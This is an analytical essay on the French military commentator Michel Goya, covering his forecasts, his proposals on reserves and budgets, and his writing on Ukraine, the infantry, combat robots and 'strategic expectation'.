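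Goya did not show his calculation, but the total is plausible. The United States has nearly five times France's population, and at the peak it had about 170,000 troops in Iraq, a similar number of contractors and some 100,000 Sunni militiamen on its payroll. Comparing the total with 15,000 is less fair, because that figure covers only French soldiers. Counting only soldiers, the gap is between 15,000 and 45,000. The American effort was also very expensive, whereas Goya assumed a tight budget.

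That is why reserves matter so much to his proposal. France had about 450,000 reservists in 1990 and 33,000 in 2021. The United States spends around a tenth of its defence budget on its reserves and National Guard, which provide about 30 per cent of an expeditionary force. Goya suggested moving rarely used capabilities such as tanks into the reserve, and regretted that France had not kept its battlefield air defence there instead of letting it nearly disappear. For five years after he left, the army could have recalled Goya himself, but he told the Assemblée nationale in 2021 that nobody had ever asked for his address.

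The deputy Thomas Gassilloud asked where the money would come from if the budget stayed the same. Goya replied that a reserve always looks like waste to an accountant until a surprise makes not having one more expensive. This is a good argument, but he didn't identify a saving. In 2021 he was more specific, saying that the 1.5 billion euros a year projected for a new national service scheme for teenagers would be better spent on reserves and volunteers.

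He also wanted cheaper equipment alongside the best. France could reuse the hulls of surplus Leclerc tanks, buy and sell second-hand, and stop using Rafale jets and Tigre helicopters in Africa where simpler aircraft would do. It had waited until six years after leaving Afghanistan to replace its old rifle, though the new one had been available since 2005 and the whole purchase cost only 1.5 per cent of one year's equipment budget. Lespinois agreed that France needed more mass but suggested getting some of it from drones.

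They differed more on technology. Goya said that France had conducted 32 wars and major stabilisation operations since 1961, and that the quality of the soldiers, not numbers or equipment, explained who won the fighting. Lespinois replied that this did not hold in the air or at sea, and gave the example of the French pilots of 1940, who fought bravely in inferior aircraft and lost. Goya's sample also consists largely of fights against irregular forces, so it provides little evidence about how well good soldiers would do against a modern army.

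He argued that when France failed, the fault usually lay with politicians who had chosen a bad strategy or were afraid of casualties. Since 1962, France had lost more than ten soldiers in a single day four times: at Bedo in Chad in 1970, in Beirut in 1983, at Uzbin in Afghanistan in 2008 and in a helicopter accident in Mali in 2019. Each time, he said, the government reconsidered the operation, so an enemy only has to kill several soldiers at once to have a strategic effect. Yet France gives the lowest priority to buying equipment for the infantry and engineers, who suffer most of the deaths.

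The pattern is real but weaker than he suggested. France left Beirut within months of the attack. But after Uzbin, parliament voted to stay in Afghanistan, and after the accident in Mali, the government sent 600 more soldiers to the Sahel.

### Two forecasts

Goya told the committee that open war between states had become unlikely, though France should still prepare for it. Three months later Azerbaijan went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and in February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine. The invasion is particularly awkward for him because he had used Russia and Ukraine as an example of confrontation, his term for a struggle short of open war. On 17 December 2021, when Russian troops were already massing near Ukraine, he still told the resilience inquiry that a great conventional war of the kind people had feared during the Cold War was "for now excluded".

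The forecast is partly defensible, because he was describing what French forces should expect to do, and France armed Ukraine without joining the fighting. He also told the inquiry that things could change very quickly, and recalled that in 1910 Churchill had regretted being born too late for military glory. But the forecast was a poor guide to the next two years, and it is hard to score because he did not say what probability he meant by "improbable".

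Goya also forecast that the defence budget, which had stayed between 30 and 40 billion constant euros since the mid-1970s, would probably not go much higher because the country had so many other needs. This was already a bold forecast in 2020. Theatrum Belli's *E. Macron à la reconquête des cœurs et des esprits des militaires* reports that the law then in force planned 295 billion for 2019 to 2025, an average of 42 billion a year before inflation. Past governments had often failed to fund such plans, so Goya had some reason for doubt. But in *Message aux Commandeurs* (2021), the Chief of the Defence Staff (CEMA) wrote that the state had paid the first instalments in full, which he called unusual in recent history.

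By 2025 the budget was 50.5 billion euros, or roughly 44 billion at 2020 prices. That is above Goya's range, though perhaps not "much higher". The law that parliament passed in 2023 provides 413 billion for 2024 to 2030, an average of 59 billion a year before inflation. If those plans are carried out, he will have been wrong about the budget too, largely because of the war in Ukraine.

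## Commentary on current wars and the later books, 2022 to 2026

*Le temps des guépards* ("The Time of the Cheetahs") came out in early 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. It is a history of French military operations since 1961 and expands on the outline Goya gave deputies in 2020. Guépard was also the army's name for the units it kept on alert to deploy at short notice. The subtitle refers to these operations as "France's world war", a phrase Theatrum Belli later borrowed to present a dossier on the French forces.

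Goya argues that France has hardly stopped fighting since it left Algeria. Few people noticed, because the campaigns were small, distant and fought by professional units. The units could reach a crisis quickly and often won their battles, but they were too few to control a large country for long.

The book appeared just as this kind of war was becoming less important in French planning. President Macron announced on 17 February 2022 that French troops would leave Mali, and Russia invaded Ukraine a week later.

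### Ukraine, on television and in print

The invasion made Goya a regular commentator on French television. Theatrum Belli, in a comment on generals in the media, attributes the demand for such experts to the disappearance of military knowledge among journalists and the public. The journalist Jean-Michel Aphatie had complained that French commanders did not explain the war as the American chief of staff did in his regular briefings, a gap that retired officers could fill.

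The dates of Goya's work for particular channels are uncertain. In June 2026 he was a military consultant on the French news channel LCI, according to *French military expert*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

Goya did not expect Russia to invade Ukraine, a mistake he admitted in *L'ours et le renard* ("The Bear and the Fox", 2023). He wrote the book with Jean Lopez, a historian of the Red Army, as a conversation in which one asks questions and the other answers. Rouhart (2024) quotes the opening exchange in a review of the book, where both men say they had not believed in an invasion. Goya had thought that Moscow used force brutally but prudently, and that Soviet and Russian leaders had always drawn back from a risk they could not reduce to an acceptable level.

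That rule may have been sound, and Goya may have been wrong to assume that Putin saw the same risk he did. As the two men explain later in the book, the Russians expected to defeat the Ukrainian army in a lightning war, as they had the Georgian army in 2008. A cautious leader who expects an easy victory can still order a reckless invasion. To predict it, Goya would have needed to know how badly Moscow misjudged Ukraine, which is much harder to learn than the number of Russian troops at the border.

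The book covers the war up to April 2023. By then the Russians had failed to take Kyiv and had turned to the "liberation" of the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. The authors warn that they lack hindsight, that both sides' casualty figures are unreliable and that, as Europeans, they are not neutral. They conclude that Ukraine had won two battles but that the war was still undecided.

This was a cautious judgement at a time when many in the West had high hopes for Ukraine's coming offensive, and later events have supported it. The offensive began that June and failed to break through. Russia then advanced slowly for two years, and the war was still going on in December 2026. Rouhart finds the authors mostly objective but regrets that they say little about religion, since the Russian Orthodox Church has blessed the troops. He also calls Goya a former naval officer, an easy mistake given the name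 "troupes de marine".

Goya followed it with *L'embrasement* (2024), on the war between Israel and Hamas.

By June 2026 he had become more definite about Ukraine. He said on LCI that the Russians had run out of new ideas after introducing drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, old bombs fitted with guidance kits, and infantry pay of seven times the average salary. He said the Ukrainians were still inventing, citing the company Fire Point's work on an interceptor to replace the American Patriot missile and the army's changes to its corps, headquarters and infantry contracts. He concluded that the trend was "still on Ukraine's side".

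The following months mostly bore him out. Ancel (2026) writes in *Entre provocations et négociations, la guerre russe contre l'Ukraine* that Russia lost a net 20 square kilometres in November 2026. Over the previous twelve months it had gained about 500, as much as in a single month in 2025. Those figures support Goya on the trend, but they cannot show that new ideas caused it, because Russian losses, money and the supply of recruits also affect how fast an army advances. Goya also did not say how long he expected the trend to last.

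### How the Ukrainians retook the Lyman pocket

Goya best illustrated his view in a Substack post of 12 September 2026, which has the same title, *Assaut*, as his account of the Vrbanja bridge. He begins by claiming that a land battle is still the most powerful way to get strategic results, and that commentators on Ukraine and Iran had rather forgotten this.

The battle took place in Donetsk province, north of the cities of Sloviansk and Kramatorsk, which Russia needs to complete its conquest of the Donbas. Russia's 20th Army had crossed the river Zherebets in May 2025. Its soldiers then advanced slowly in small groups, supported by drones, and after a year they held a triangle of ground 15 to 20 kilometres on each side, north of the town of Lyman. Ukraine's 3rd Corps pushed them back to the river in three months.

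The Ukrainians first hid their preparations, keeping some new equipment out of sight until the day of the attack, and even the Russian bloggers who follow the front daily noticed nothing. On 22 May they created what Goya calls a "blinding bubble" over the Russian positions. They neutralised the Russian observation drones, jammed those that had no cable, and located and silenced radios, which the Russians needed because they could no longer use Starlink satellites. Meanwhile, artillery and medium-range drones struck command posts and supplies in the rear.

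A whole mechanised battalion then attacked the village of Nove in light armoured vehicles. The Ukrainians had not risked so many vehicles at once for a long time, because drones usually find and destroy them. After this first breach, platoons of assault infantry advanced methodically with drones and ground robots, and two more brigades attacked from the south. The Russians dropped hundreds of guided bombs but manoeuvred little. They withdrew at the end of August, just as Putin announced the capture of Sviatohirsk, a village in the pocket. The Ukrainian corps commander promptly had himself filmed in the village.

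Goya attributes the success largely to organisation. Until spring 2025 the Ukrainian army had no permanent headquarters between its brigades and the central command. It then created 18 corps, several of which were still forming in 2026. Each corps is meant to run a battle with 30,000 to 50,000 men along a few dozen kilometres of front. France has one headquarters of this kind. Goya's explanation resembles his account of 1918, when the French also gained more from combining their weapons than from any single weapon.

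He also concludes that surprise is still possible on a battlefield full of sensors. In *Ukraine*, an article published four days later on a Ukrainian operation called Vivaldi, Mihaely (2026) explains that this is because drones show an army what its enemy is doing but not what the enemy intends. Goya gives a second case, a Ukrainian attack in Zaporizhzhia province in January 2026 that the Russians also failed to see coming.

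Two cases are enough to prove that surprise is possible, but not to estimate how often attempts at it fail. Goya wrote within two weeks of the Russian withdrawal and had to guess at some of the units involved, marking those guesses with "probably" and "perhaps".

### Théorie du combattant

His longest recent book, *Théorie du combattant* (Goya, 2025), is about the men in those assault platoons. It starts in the Uzbin valley in Afghanistan, where on 18 August 2008 the Taliban and their local allies caught a French infantry platoon in an ambush nobody had foreseen, killing ten soldiers and wounding 21.

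Goya builds his case on the contradiction between France's shock at the deaths and how little it had done to prevent such a disaster. His subject is "close combatants", nearly all of them infantrymen or special forces, whose job is to kill or be killed in direct contact with the enemy. He argues that if their deaths become a national event, equipping and training them should be a national priority. It never has been, and France has fewer close combatants than ever before.

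Goya traces the infantryman's trade from the industrial age, when light automatic weapons transformed it, to the end of the Second World War. After 1945, aircraft, missiles and communications were repeatedly transformed, while the infantryman changed little. Goya blames the belief that progress elsewhere would make up for neglecting the infantry. He also blames large, politically visible weapons programmes for taking money from small ones, such as tactical drones, ammunition and personal equipment. He adds that governments could avoid preparing soldiers for war as long as they didn't call an operation a war.

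Goya claims that a German infantry company of 1944 could have destroyed the platoon at Uzbin just as well as the Afghans did with their old Soviet weapons. Sixty years of progress in equipment had not given thirty Frenchmen on a mountainside a decisive advantage over men with rifles, machine guns and rockets.

But a company is much larger than a platoon and, like the Taliban, it would have had the advantage of surprise. A modern platoon might lose to such a force even with much better equipment. The comparison would be more useful if the numbers were equal and both sides knew the other was there. The French at Uzbin also needed to find the enemy before being fired on, and a small drone would have helped them do that more than a better rifle.

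Goya then discusses the problems Western close combatants face today, when their opponents, often irregular fighters, are more numerous than ever. He asks in the book whether close combat is "an eternal return" or "a revolution to come", and the war in Ukraine provides evidence for both answers.

Ifri's study of drones (2025) attributes 60 to 70 per cent of all losses in Ukraine that year to drone strikes. In the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, drones accounted for about 45 per cent of the vehicles and guns destroyed. These percentages measure different things, so they do not give a rate of growth, but a weapon that causes most of the losses has changed how soldiers live and move. The French Army's Observatoire des Conflits (2025) was more reserved. After a thousand days of war, it saw some of the most archaic forms of combat alongside an unprecedented wealth of technology, but no fundamental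 break.

These findings are compatible. In the First World War, artillery caused most of the casualties, but infantrymen still had to take the trenches. The share of losses shows what kills soldiers, but Goya mainly asks who takes and holds ground. By his account, infantry still did this at Lyman, once drones and jammers had made it possible to move.

### Robots under fire

Goya's connection with military robots goes back at least to his time at IRSEM, the defence ministry's research institute. Its *Robotique et guerres futures* (2012) thanks Goya for his trust and Gérard de Boisboissel, a research engineer at the Saint-Cyr officer schools, for his help. Ten years later, in *Le comportement du fantassin dans le combat robotisé*, de Boisboissel drew on Goya's work on fear to ask how robots would affect that fear.

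He used the 2014 book *Sous le feu* and an earlier study of the same name, which the army's doctrine centre put online in 2006 and Saint-Cyr cadets have to read. Some of his answers are encouraging. Infantrymen suffer most of their losses while looking for the enemy or when they hit a mine, and a robot can go first. Frightened men shoot badly because aiming exposes them, so a soldier could identify the target and let a machine aim, but it would fire only when he authorised it. Robots can also carry packs and ammunition and bring back the wounded.

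Other answers are less encouraging for robot vendors. A soldier under fire can keep track of about seven things at most, and his weapon, orders and comrades already account for much of that number. He cannot also steer a machine, and may forget that it is there. De Boisboissel therefore wants the operators in a separate robotic support element, slightly behind the fighting and close to the commander.

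He also thinks that robots add nothing to group spirit and may weaken it. Soldiers under fire bunch together for comfort, which a machine can't give them. They will trust a remote-controlled robot if they know its operator is a comrade sharing some of their risk, but much less if he is far away and safe. If a unit starts to run, its men may run faster and leave the robots to cover them.

In earlier exercises, the whole unit had slowed to the robot's pace. Soldiers kept looking back to see whether it was following, and at every stream or wood they had to check that it could get across.

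Enemy robots cause a different kind of fear. A soldier who hears a drone overhead does not know whether it is watching him, directing artillery or about to attack, so he keeps his head down. De Boisboissel expected future operations to begin with a fight for control of the air and then of the radio spectrum, because most robots are useless without communications. The Ukrainian operation at Lyman began in much this way.

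In his paper he argues from Goya's principles, with a few examples in support, and he says himself that someone should study how men behave under fire with and without robots. One example is shaky, because he cites reports that Russian robots helped take rebel positions in Syria in December 2015 but puts the result in the conditional.

A stronger example came on 13 April 2026, when President Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had captured a position using only drones and ground robots. He called it the first such capture in history. No men followed the robots in this attack, whereas de Boisboissel had imagined robots as a first wave that would absorb the initial shock ahead of the men, like the light tanks of 1918.

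Much of *Sous le feu* does not apply to such an assault. A robot can get stuck or lose its signal, but it does not freeze from fear, as some of Lieutenant Héluin's marines did at the Vrbanja bridge. De Boisboissel's point about trust also matters less when no infantrymen are beside the machine.

But the defenders are still afraid. Feist (2026), in *L'homme et la machine de combat*, describes a video that a Ukrainian news site published in January 2026. It shows three Russian soldiers leaving a shelter and surrendering to an armed robot, which the site described as equipped with artificial intelligence. A soldier may find it easier to surrender to a machine he can't hurt, or he may fear that it won't understand his surrender. Neither Goya's theory nor de Boisboissel's paper establishes which reaction is more likely.

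One captured position does not make infantry obsolete. In the battle at Lyman, which started five weeks after Zelensky's announcement, assault platoons still led the advance, with robots alongside. A French Sénat report of July 2026 mentions logistics as a notable use of ground robots, the humbler role that de Boisboissel also gave them. Ukraine wants robots to do more. Pujol (2026) reports in *Après les drones, l'Ukraine veut maintenant son armée de robots humanoïdes* that Mykhailo Fedorov launched an "Army of Robots" in September to take over the most dangerous missions, and promised a first humanoid robot in action within six months.

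Goya treats all these machines as equipment that a good army learns to combine with infantry. He says very little about artificial intelligence. He attributes the victory at Lyman to secrecy, jamming, competent staffs and good soldiers, not to AI.

This gap matters because artificial intelligence could weaken one of the methods Goya describes. The Ukrainians jammed Russian drones by cutting the radio link to their operators. The Sénat reports that artificial intelligence is making drones more autonomous, and a drone that can find its own way to a target no longer needs the link. An attacker would then have to shoot it down or hide from it, and the blinding bubble would be much harder to create.

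### Strategic expectation

On 7 November 2026 Goya published the text of a talk he had given at a journalism school in Paris. In *Modèles d'armée et défis* (La voie de l'épée, 2026), he explains how a country should choose what to prepare for. He compares preparing for war in peacetime to learning to swim without being allowed into the water. Armies are also slow to change, and he compares a large one to an ocean liner whose owners want to turn it into an aircraft carrier.

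Goya uses "strategic expectation" (*espérance stratégique*), which he adapts from expected value in mathematics and which is an event's importance multiplied by its probability. He gives no numbers, but as an illustration, if planners rate the destruction of the country at 10,000 and put its probability at 1 per cent, its expectation is 100. A small intervention in Africa that rates 20 and is certain to happen has an expectation of 20, so planners should put the unlikely event first.

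His own example is France around 1961. France had survived its defeat by Germany in 1940, but by the end of the 1950s Soviet thermonuclear missiles could destroy almost all of it within hours. Goya compares the Soviet Union to a strong man who also has a pistol. France could neither kill him before he fired nor stop the bullet. It could only get a pistol of its own and make sure it could still shoot after being hit, which strategists call a second-strike capability. In the formula, deterrence lowers the probability of the event but leaves its importance unchanged.

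France's nuclear weapons could not deter every threat. France would not use them over an insult, or even an attack on a neighbour, if the enemy could retaliate with its own. It therefore also needed the conscript army, which could fight beside its allies in Germany. Goya's first regiment was part of that army.

Many people now call the insults and provocations hybrid war, an expression Goya never uses. In *Je n'aime pas l'expression « guerre hybride »* (2026), he traces its popularity to a 2005 article by two American Marine officers, Frank Hoffman and James Mattis. They used it for enemies who combine regular and guerrilla methods, an idea that Goya says was already in Sun Tzu.

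Strategic expectation is a useful corrective for planners who prepare only for what they think likely. Goya borrows from the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb the contrast between a stable world, in which people know roughly what can happen, and one in which the rules change abruptly. He most wants countries to use the calculation when they are entering a new era, but it is weakest then because they know least about the probabilities. If the stakes are as high as national destruction, raising the estimated probability from 0.1 to 1 per cent makes the result ten times larger, and there may be no evidence for choosing between the two estimates.

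The idea clarifies his advice to deputies in 2020 that France should prepare for open war between states even though he thought it unlikely. By his own formula, that advice did not depend on his forecast being right.
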